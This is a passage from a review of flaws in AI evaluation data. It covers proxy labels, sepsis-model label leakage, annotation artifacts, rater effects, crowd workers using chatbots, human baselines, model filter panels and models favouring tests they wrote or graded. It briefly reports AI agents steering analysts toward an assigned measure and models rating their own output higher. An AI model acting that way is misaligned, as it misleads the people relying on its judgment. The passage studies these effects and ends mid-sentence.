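The paper's better-known, larger figure comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced white patients above the 97th-percentile threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold, which raised the share of Black patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the disparity, but a hospital should not expect as large a change from a new label, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model has to predict.

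The case for using cost is that insurers measure it well and one aim of the programmes is to save money. The Society of Actuaries also used cost to compare ten widely used algorithms, including this one. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, but note that the programmes do not reduce total costs. They mainly prevent medical crises, so avoidable costs or chronic conditions would suit their purpose better. The algorithm's accuracy in predicting spending was therefore poor evidence that it could identify the patients who most needed help.

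### Sepsis and the timing of treatment

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which offers a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. It flagged 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis.

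The two evaluations labeled sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so a case that every doctor missed could be absent from the labels. Wong and colleagues counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other.

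Clinicians' actions can also raise a model's score directly, a problem researchers call label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics and a blood culture. The orders enter the patient's electronic record and make the model's score jump at 10:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:00. An evaluation that uses every score before 11:00 credits the model with a 40-minute warning, although the doctor had acted before the score rose.

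*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at one hospital. In 84.8% of the 3,766 sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
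| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before both the criteria and the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

All three rows cover the same patients and model. In the last row, 5% of alerts were correct, which is no better than guessing, since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis. Leakage may not account for the whole drop, because an earlier cutoff also gives the model less information about each patient.

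Epic objected to the low alert threshold that Wong and colleagues chose, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the AUC does not depend on a threshold. Michigan Medicine used a threshold of 6 for its alerts, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

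Labels do not explain all the variation between studies. A later study of nine hospitals found that the Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each health system trains on its own patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system and compared its scores with each of three official definitions of sepsis. Clinicians could not see the scores, so the model's alerts did not affect treatment.

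| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Correct alerts | Typical warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

SEP-1 gave the highest AUC, although the hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3. A vendor could truthfully report any of the three AUCs. Even with the highest AUC, more than nine in ten alerts would be false at the thresholds in the table. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across four health systems, and also many false alarms.

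Dutta and colleagues also repeated the timing test and reported no significant loss of performance before treatment. This may be partly because the Sepsis-3 definition sets the start of sepsis at the culture or the antibiotics, so excluding scores after those orders probably removes very little. When they instead excluded scores after the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. But a measure that depends more on the share of correct alerts rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the evidence on leakage in the new version is mixed.

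### Language models that build risk tools

Accurate records can still mislead when past decisions changed the outcomes they record. Suppose a child-welfare agency has identical files on 100 families, and half of the families would be referred again if the agency did nothing. The agency investigates 80 of them and provides services, and only 10% of those 80 are referred again. The records then show new referrals for 8 of these 80 families and 10 of the other 20, or 18% overall. A model that predicts 18% will match the records, but a worker deciding whether to investigate a similar family needs to know that the risk without help is 50%.

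Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models notice this problem when they write code for risk prediction. Let X be the information on file, T be 1 if the agency intervened and 0 if it did not, and Y be the recorded outcome. Y(0) is the outcome without intervention. Under certain assumptions,

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

which means that developers can estimate the risk without intervention by training only on people who received none. In the example, the 20 families without an investigation give the correct 50%. The main assumptions are that the file contains everything relevant to both the agency's decision and the outcome, and that some people with every kind of file went without intervention.

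The researchers gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic tasks in child welfare, health care and employment. Without a hint, the six older models never handled the problem correctly in child welfare or health care, and did so in 20% of employment responses. The five newer models, tested in September 2026, succeeded in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of health-care responses and 78% of employment responses. In 57% of their child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of responses were correct. The newer models did almost as well when the prompt described only the intervention and how the agency would use the predictions.

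A language model graded the responses, and the researchers compared its grades with one author's assessments. They chose this problem partly because it has a practical solution under the right conditions. Proxy labels are harder to fix, because even after some people are left out, the labels still record arrests rather than offences, or costs rather than illnesses.

Other researchers have used language models to make the predictions directly. Zhang and Coston cite a study of recidivism in which the models generally did worse than traditional methods and people. If the labels in such a test are arrests, a better score may again only mean that the model predicts policing better.

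Language models may also influence which label people choose. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which expert analysts worked with AI agents that were randomly instructed to favour a particular outcome measure. The analysts chose the measure their agent was told to favour 92% of the time.

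## Experiments on the people who write, label and sit the tests

When no institution has recorded an answer, benchmark makers usually pay people to supply one. Some of these people write the items, and others label them or rate a system's replies. Researchers may also have people take the finished test, to give a human score to compare with an AI system's. To find out how much these people affect the results, researchers have hidden part of an item, modelled different ways of assigning raters and varied the conditions under which people answer.

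### Clues that writers leave

In a natural language inference test, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For SNLI, a large test of this kind from 2015, paid workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each answer.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have been right about a third of the time, but it was right on 67.0% of SNLI's test items. It was also right on 53.9% and 52.3% of items in the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts.

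The classifier succeeded because the writers had used the same few tricks. To write a true sentence quickly, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a sentence that might be true, they added a cause or a purpose. For a false one, they often used a word like "nobody", or described people as sleeping, which contradicts any activity. Mentions of cats signaled a contradiction, probably because so many captions described dogs. Researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of them. Their example described two dogs running through a field, and used "animals outdoors" in the entailed sentence and "to catch a stick" in the neutral one. Similar wording was common in the data.

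Gururangan and colleagues measured the link between a word w and an answer c by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ]

Here p(w, c) is the share of hypotheses that contain the word and have that answer, p(w) is the share that contain the word, and p(c) is the share that have the answer. Suppose a word appears in 2% of hypotheses, and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. If the word were unrelated to the answer, about 0.67% of hypotheses would be contradictions that contain it. If the actual share is 1.8%, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1. A classifier that answers "contradiction" for every hypothesis containing the word will be right nine times in ten. In SNLI, even the words most strongly associated with an answer were rare, so the classifier had to combine many clues. One was sentence length, since neutral hypotheses tended to be longer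 than entailed ones.

The researchers then split the SNLI test items by whether the classifier had answered them correctly, and tested three systems that saw both sentences and were strong for the time.

| System | All items | Items the classifier got right | Items the classifier got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

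Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the systems relied heavily on artifacts. The gap of about 20 points fits that explanation, but items without helpful clues may also need harder reasoning. A system that used only the classifier's clues would have scored close to zero in the last column, so DIIN must have made real use of the premise.

Deleting the easy items would not have fixed the test. If the makers removed every contradiction containing "no", any remaining item with that word would have one of the other two answers, so the word would still be a clue. None of the easy items is wrong, and some test useful knowledge, such as that a dog is an animal.

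Individual writers also have habits that a model can learn to recognise. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three benchmarks whose makers had recorded who wrote each item. Adding the writer's identity to each item raised the accuracy of BERT, a language model of the time, from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance. The text itself often revealed who had written it. For example, one person had written 24% of the OpenBookQA questions, and BERT could recognise that person's questions well.

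When Geva and colleagues tested BERT on OpenBookQA questions by writers absent from its training data, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. To check whether the most productive writers had simply written harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of one writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, so the questions were not inherently hard. The same change had almost no effect on MultiNLI, whose 380 writers shared the work more evenly. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test sets, much as the pathology researchers kept each hospital's slides in one group.

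Developers trained these older systems on items from the same pool of writers as the test items. Language models now usually take a benchmark without such training, so an individual writer's habits should matter less, unless the items have leaked into the models' training data. But current models can still answer many questions when a vital part of the question is missing. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models beat chance when they saw only the answer choices, although longer reasoning did not significantly improve their scores.

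*From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on four medical benchmarks. Given only the four answer choices, the strongest models could reconstruct about 25% of the hidden questions. They may have inferred the questions from the choices or memorized them in training, so the result is not clear evidence of artifacts. In six pairs of models from the same provider, the larger model's average lead over the smaller one was 13.4 points without answer choices and 10.1 points with them.

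A model can sometimes answer an item correctly without seeing the question even when the item is not flawed. *BenchMarker* (2026) has three strong models attempt each item from its choices alone, and distinguishes between the ways they succeed. Models scored much higher on items that they could answer from the choices, but slightly lower on items that the tool flagged as containing a shortcut. Whether shortcuts seem to inflate scores depends on how an evaluator defines a shortcut.

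Models can also do well on visual tests without the images. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six visual benchmarks. Without any images, they kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and medical benchmarks were among the worst affected. This ratio overstates the problem because it includes correct guesses. If a model scores 85% on two-choice questions with the images and 55% without them, it has kept 65% of its accuracy but is only five points better than guessing. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from two-choice versions of 960 items, and all 20 models fell to between 49% and 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

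Newer inference tests also vary in how much the hypothesis alone gives away the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypotheses written by language models contain artifacts too. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of knowledge about Southeast Asian cultures, two models' F1 scores fell from 77–88% to 21–29% when the models saw only the hypothesis. This suggests the test has few simple clues but doesn't rule them out, because an F1 score averaged over three labels can fall that low if a model gives nearly every item the same label.

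### How many raters, and from where

Some labels, such as whether a chatbot's reply is safe, have no correct answer apart from what people think. Benchmark makers commonly ask three to five people about each item and keep the majority's answer. If the same few people rate everything, adding items does not make the result much more reliable.

Suppose the share of replies that a rater calls unsafe varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, because some people are stricter than others. If the same five people rate all 1,000 replies, the choice of raters alone gives the average a standard error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. It would still be 4.5 points with 100,000 replies. If 5,000 different people each gave one rating, the standard error would be 10/√5,000, or 0.14 points. A calculation that treats all 5,000 ratings as independent is right when there are 5,000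 raters, but greatly understates the standard error when there are only five.

Studying this problem requires knowing who gave each rating, which most public datasets omit. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used some datasets that include this information. In DICES-350, each of 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In a Stanford dataset, 17,280 people rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments. The comments were divided into batches of 20, and the same group of people rated every comment in a batch.

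The researchers simulated comparisons in which they knew which system was better. For the human reference, they drew items and raters at random from the data. System A's responses were a second draw of human ratings for the same items, so A resembled people as closely as possible. They created system B in the same way but altered a fixed share of its responses at random. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed for a statistical test to detect that A was better (p < 0.05).

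| Data | Share of B's responses altered | Measure | Ratings needed if raters are drawn afresh for each item | Ratings needed if raters stay the same across items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 30% | agreement with majority label | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DICES | 20% | agreement with majority label | 25,000 | not reached at 50,000 |
| DICES | 20% | distance between rating distributions | 1,000 | 2,500 |
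| Toxicity | 30% | agreement with majority label | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity | 30% | distance between rating distributions | 500 | 1,000 |

In the last column, raters stayed the same within each batch of the toxicity data. The top row doesn't show that the p-value was 0.019 with fresh raters and 0.045 with the same ones. An evaluator who ignores which rater rated which item will therefore judge some differences significant when they are not. The fivefold increase in the fourth row is approximate because Pandita and colleagues tried only one budget between 500 and 2,500, which was 1,000.

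On DICES, comparing the whole spread of ratings instead of only the majority's answer helped, as did collecting up to 100 ratings per item. But at 100 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only ten conversations, a small sample for a claim about everything a chatbot might be asked. The simulated errors were also random, whereas real systems tend to fail on particular kinds of item.

Who the raters are can matter as well as how many there are, especially if they live in different countries. In *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built a test with partners in Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Each of its 6,448 prompts combines a short question with a picture, such as "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. Giving a clock is harmless but taboo in Chinese-speaking cultures, because the phrase for it sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral.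 Three raters who know the local culture judge a sample of the models' replies for safety and, separately, for cultural appropriateness. A reply recommending the clock can therefore be safe but inappropriate, and raters from elsewhere could easily miss the problem.

The partners chose topics where local laws and customs matter, so Pluralis cannot show how often a rater's country changes the label of an ordinary item. Parrish and colleagues also cite a study of memes in five languages, in which people from five countries differed substantially over what counted as hate speech. The AI models in that study agreed most with the American raters. An evaluator who used only American labels would have overrated those models for use in the other four countries.

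Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found that answers were much more stable across groups of raters. They asked 550 people about 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to the team. Ten people judged each dilemma by choosing the better of two actions. Raters in England, in the United States and elsewhere all chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time. Women and men differed by no more than two percentage points on any of the four traits studied. The largest differences between sizeable groups were about five points. For example, raters aged 18 to 34 chose the more empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% to 42% for older groups.

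These figures are averages over many dilemmas, and equal averages can hide disagreement. If younger people favoured empathy in half of the cases and older people in the other half, both groups would average 50% while disagreeing about every case. Most of the raters came from the United States and the United Kingdom. The study is good evidence that age and gender barely affect the overall average for such advice in those two countries. It does not contradict Pluralis, which covers other countries and tests specific customs. It also does not show that a few raters are enough, because individuals can disagree strongly even when groups have the same average.

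### Paid workers who use language models

An evaluator may also not know whether an answer came from a person. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers in June 2023 to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written for an earlier study, then used it to estimate the probability that each of the 46 new summaries was written with a language model. The estimate was above 50% for 21 summaries (46%) and at least 98% for 15 (33%).

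The range of 33% to 46% therefore reflects the choice of threshold. Because there were so few summaries, the 95% intervals are wide, together running from 20% to 61%. The workers' keystrokes, which the classifier did not use, support its labels. The classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. It labelled as synthetic ten of the 13 pasted summaries that shared less than a tenth of their text with the original abstract.

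Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) ran a larger study on Prolific, a similar site aimed at researchers. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* reports estimated language model use of 33% to 35% among 168 workers in July 2023. The team then divided 720 more workers among nine versions of the task. Estimated use was 27.6% with no countermeasures, and fell to 15.9% when workers were asked directly not to use language models and saw the abstract as an image, which prevented copying. Merely asking workers to use their own words made little difference.

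Workers' own reports were less reliable. The researchers identified 31 people who had finished impossibly fast or pasted text from ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 admitted using a language model. Countermeasures may also make the remaining use harder to detect, since a worker who cannot paste leaves fewer traces.

Whether this spoils the data depends on their purpose. Summaries that the classifier attributed to a language model kept 40% of the key terms in the abstract, compared with 31% for the others, but they were more alike. That might be acceptable if the aim is a good summary, but it is a serious problem if the data are supposed to show what people think, or if evaluators use them to test a similar model. Suppose a model agrees with unaided workers on 70% of labels, and workers copied 30% of the labels from that model. Its measured agreement will be 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 100% = 79%. If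 countermeasures reduce copying to 16%, the figure will be about 75%, still above the true 70%.

Both experiments took place in 2023 and used a task that is tedious for people and easy for a language model. Better models may have made the practice more common since then, but the experiments cannot show by how much.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 100 had collected free-text answers from paid workers, and 44 of those 100 had noticed answers that they attributed to language models. Because this 44% is the share of researchers who had ever noticed the problem, it can't update the 2023 estimates of how many workers or summaries were affected. Some researchers may have missed machine-written answers, and others may have mistaken fluent human writing for a machine's.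 The most common signs they mentioned were an AI-like style and very fast answers, and only five had used detection software.

The survey is more informative about how researchers respond. Of the 44, 57% had excluded suspect answers from their data, and six had kept them without any special treatment. Half of the ten who had expected the problem but taken no precautions did not know what to do. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a separate study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions.

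It is harder to tell whether a language model produced a label than a summary, because a label has no writing style. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose comparing workers' answers with one another instead. The evaluator has a language model answer the questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. Within a group, a worker gains points for agreeing with another worker on the same question and loses points for matching that worker's answer to a different question.

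Suppose a model calls 100 replies safe, but careful people consider 20 of them unsafe. Two careful workers who always judge alike agree on the same reply 100% of the time. Their answers to two replies picked at random match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so they score 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. Two workers who copy the model answer "safe" every time, so their answers match 100% of the time in both comparisons and they score zero.

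Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real labels with simulated cheaters and found it more robust than the alternatives when workers used a mixture of strategies. It is less suited to people who form their own opinion first and then combine it with the model's. It also depends on the evaluator's model giving similar answers to the model the cheaters used.

### The score that counts as human

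Developers often say that a system has reached or passed human performance. The human baseline is the score that some group of people got on the test, and it depends on who they were and how they took it. Suppose specialists would score 93% on the invented hospital's 1,000 X-rays, and trainee doctors 86%. The system's 90% would be above the human baseline if the researchers recruited trainees, but below it if they recruited specialists.

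Kang and colleagues examined 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and 28 of those did not give the number of participants. One paper stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues stress that the original studies may have been careful, but readers cannot tell.

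To measure how much such details matter, they took 96 items from each of ten benchmarks and reduced every item to two answer choices. They tested 100 people online through Prolific and 20 in person. Each image stayed on the screen either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short to move the eyes, or for as long as the participant wanted. Participants saw the question either before the image or only afterwards. Another 33 people answered 192 of the items with the original two to five choices. The table gives the online results.

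| Viewing time | Question first shown | All 960 items, two choices | The 192 items, two choices | The 192 items, original choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | after the image | 66.9% | 59.2% | 41.1% |
| 80 ms | before the image | 68.7% | 62.3% | 41.5% |
| unlimited | after the image | 75.8% | 67.2% | 51.0% |
| unlimited | before the image | 81.0% | 73.6% | 57.8% |

Human accuracy varied by 14 points overall and by 24 on RealWorldQA, one of the ten benchmarks. Thirteen of the 20 models outscored people who had only glimpsed the image and had not yet seen the question, but only six outscored people who saw the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Few benchmark makers would use an 80-millisecond glimpse as their baseline, so the 14-point range exaggerates the likely error. But even with unlimited time, people scored 5 points lower when they saw the question after the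 image instead of before it, and readers of most of the 101 papers could not tell which order the benchmark makers used.

The number of choices had a larger effect, though mostly because of guessing. People who know the answers to a share k of the items and guess the rest score k + (1 − k)/2 with two choices and about k + (1 − k)/4 with the original ones. In the bottom row, the scores of 73.6% and 57.8% correspond to k of 47% and 44%, so people knew nearly the same share of the answers in both cases. A fair comparison therefore mainly requires giving people and models the same choices.

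Published baselines were sometimes much higher than any of these scores. On V\*, which involves finding small details in large images, the published figure is 98.95%, but people with unlimited time and advance knowledge of the question got only 60.6%. The most likely reason is that participants saw images no more than 6.7 inches wide and could not zoom in, so many of the details may have been too small to see. The gap was much smaller on Winoground, a test of matching captions to images, where the same group got 87.5% and the published human score is 89.5%. These comparisons are rough, because Kang and colleagues used 96 items and two choices.

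A model that beats people under those conditions may have scored higher only because it had a better view of the images. Eleven of the stronger models sometimes answered correctly where most people with unlimited time had failed. V\* and two other benchmarks with fine detail supplied 76% of these cases but only 30% of the items. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people read the question first and look at the image for as long as they like. For detailed images, they also recommend either letting people zoom in or stating that the display limited the human score.

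## Experiments on AI models that select or write the tests

Benchmark makers now use AI models to do some of the human work of choosing items, writing them and grading answers. Developers often use the resulting benchmarks to compare those same models with competing ones.

### A vote that can only lower the voter's score

Once models answered most of a test correctly, benchmark makers began to remove the easy items. They often use a filter panel, a group of AI models whose answers determine which candidate items a benchmark keeps. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, removed questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly. BigCodeBench-Hard kept only programming tasks that fewer than half of its panel had solved. Humanity's Last Exam also screened questions with models.

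Suppose the panel consists of models A, B, C and D, and an item stays in the benchmark if at most one of them solves it.

| How many of B, C and D solve the item | If A fails it | If A solves it |
|---|---|---|
| none | stays | stays |
| one | stays | drops out |
| two or three | drops out | drops out |

A's answer matters only in the middle row. Items that A fails there stay in and count against it, while items that it solves drop out and earn it no credit.

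For example, suppose there are 100 candidate items. B, C and D all fail 30 of them, exactly one of the three solves another 40, and at least two solve the remaining 30. A solves 10 items in the first group and 20 in the second. The benchmark keeps 50 items: all 30 in the first group and the 20 in the second that A fails. A solves 10 of these 50, so it scores 20%.

Suppose an outside model, E, votes in place of A. Like A, E solves 10 of the first 30 items and 20 of the 40 in the middle group, but each model solves 8 items in the middle group that the other fails. The benchmark again keeps 50 items, and A now solves 18 of them, or 36%. Voting therefore lowered A's score by 16 percentage points. On the benchmark that A helped to select, E would have scored 36% and A 20%, although the two models are equally good at both groups of items.

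Li proves that A's vote can never raise its score, whatever the panel, the threshold and the items. Replacing A with E changes the benchmark only where the other members are at the threshold and A and E disagree. Let p be the number of items that stay only if A votes, all of which A fails. Let q be the number that stay only if E votes, all of which A solves. If s is A's score on the benchmark that E helped to select, and n is the number of items that stay when A votes, A's own vote lowers its score by

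(p × s + q × (1 − s)) / n

No part of this can be negative. In the example, p and q are both 8, s is 0.36 and n is 50, which gives 0.16, or 16 points. The proof applies only if the answers used as votes are also the answers that are scored. If developers test A again with a different prompt, A may solve some items it failed before, so the size and even the direction of the effect have to be measured.

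### From one filter model to a panel of 96

The effect can be severe when a single model does all the filtering. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models, two inference tests and two tests of common sense. They filtered the tests with AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on the filter model's internal representations of random subsets of the items. AFLite removes the items that most of the classifiers get right and repeats the process until a round removes few items.

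Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI. After Phang and colleagues used the strongest model to filter the dataset, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. A tested model usually fell several places in the ranking, and never rose, when it came from the same pretrained model as the filter.

The ranking of the other models also depended on which model did the filtering. This may have been due to chance rather than a filter that was unfair to some of them. After filtering, all the scores on the two inference tests were between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could change the order.

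Filtering also kept more of the items on which human annotators had disagreed, especially when the filter model was strong. Some of these items may be hard, but others are ambiguous or mislabelled. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have a wrong label, and the filter model is marked wrong on all 50 because it answers them correctly. If the filter removes 800 easy items, the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 25%, and a better model could then score lower than a worse one.

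Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same problem when people wrote items to fool a model. In two rounds of ANLI, an inference test built this way, the targeted model scored well below chance, while most other models scored at about chance.

Larger panels reduce the penalty because each vote decides fewer items. Li measured this by drawing random panels from stored results and applying the published rules. On BigCodeBench, a member lost 4.07 points on average in a panel of 8 (95% interval 3.71 to 4.37) and 0.39 points in a panel of 96. Doubling the panel size roughly halved the penalty. On MMLU, the penalty fell more slowly, from 6.48 points with 8 members to 1.03 with 64.

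Retesting the voting models on a different version of the prompts removes only part of the penalty. BigCodeBench has two versions of each prompt, one with a detailed specification and one with a shorter instruction. When panels of 8 models voted with their answers to the detailed version, members lost 4.05 points on those answers and 1.24 on their answers to the short version. A model that fails an item in one format often fails it in the other.

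Models from the same family also tend to fail similar items, so a model can lose points because other models in its family voted. Li compared eight-member panels that had four members from one family with panels that had only one. Models from that family that had never voted scored 0.66 points lower with the concentrated panels, relative to similar models from other families (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). The effect was detectable in six of seven families. The disadvantage is small, but it could matter when two models are nearly tied.

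### The Llama-2 models and MMLU-Pro

Four of the eight models that voted on which MMLU questions to keep in MMLU-Pro were Llama-2 models. Li examined older results for five of the eight voters on the 6,580 original MMLU questions that were kept. The five scored 1.68 points lower on these questions than expected from non-voting models with similar overall accuracy (95% interval 1.39 to 1.97). Llama-2-13b scored 5.36 points lower than expected and Llama-2-7b 2.02 points lower, while Yi-6B scored 1.06 points higher.

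Li also compared how 154 systems ranked on the surviving questions with how they ranked on all the questions. Li established that 36 pairs of systems switched order, and in every pair the system that fell behind was descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. Li established no switches among the five voters and the 70 systems not derived from any voter.

These results fit the idea that the panel put models related to its members at a disadvantage, but they don't prove it. MMLU-Pro removed further questions in a later review, and the published files do not distinguish these from the questions that the panel removed. On the surviving questions, many weaker systems also scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their order was partly due to chance. On MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which have up to ten answer choices, six of the voters did 1.57 points worse than expected, but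 about one in seven comparison groups of non-voters did at least as badly.

Filtering tasks by a panel does not always change a ranking more than random selection would. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps 148 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks. Of 11,628 pairs of models, 935 were in a different order on the smaller set, which is within the range of 615 to 975 that random sets of 148 tasks usually produce. Li found no established reversal on BigCodeBench-Hard.

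### Models that come first on their own tests

Many benchmarks now contain items written by a language model. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model has an advantage on items it wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages for which models have relatively little training text (Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo). All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text graded the translations. The researchers then ranked the three translations of each text by grade, with 1 as the best rank.

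| Translator | Average rank on Gemini's test | Average rank on GPT-4.1's test | Average rank on Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Each model ranked first on its own test, so a buyer's choice of translator would depend on which model made the test. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests. Claude's self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550.

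This definition can overstate how much a model overrates itself, because the other two models also overrate themselves. Suppose three models are equally good, and each ranks itself first and both rivals 2.5. Each model's fair rank is 2, so each overrates itself by one place, but its self-bias is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure preference relative to other models, not error against a known truth.

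A model could gain from writing the texts, from grading the translations, or from both. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the model's grades with those of an independent program. Self-bias shrank to −0.124 for Gemini, −0.239 for GPT-4.1 and −0.093 for Claude. Most of GPT-4.1's advantage therefore came from writing the texts, while most of Claude's came from grading the translations.

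The advantage models gained by writing the tests came partly from repetitive text. The instructions asked for varied topics and styles, but 22.3% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba, and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's, repeated the same phrases many times. A model translated its own garbled text better than its rivals did. Models also wrote easier texts when they had to supply a translation with each one, which suggests they avoided sentences they could not translate.

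When the models wrote in English and translated into Aymara or Bemba, self-bias stayed within about 0.15 of zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that self-bias is close to zero in widely used languages. Their results for open-ended chatbot questions support this for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was about as large in English (−0.205) as in Bemba (−0.218).

The proposed remedy is to generate more texts than needed and keep the most varied ones. With the independent program as grader, using the 50 most varied texts instead of 50 random ones changed self-bias from −0.207 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.240 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.053 to 0.045 for Claude. The improvement for Gemini and GPT-4.1 was modest. A model's tests are more trustworthy when the model is not itself being evaluated. On Bemba texts, for example, all three models ranked three weaker open models in the same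 order.

### The same mistake in the question and the answer

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, used tests written by people as the standard instead of the opinions of rival models. Since one test may be harder than another, they first divide a model's score by the average score of a set of reference models on the same test. Self-bias is then

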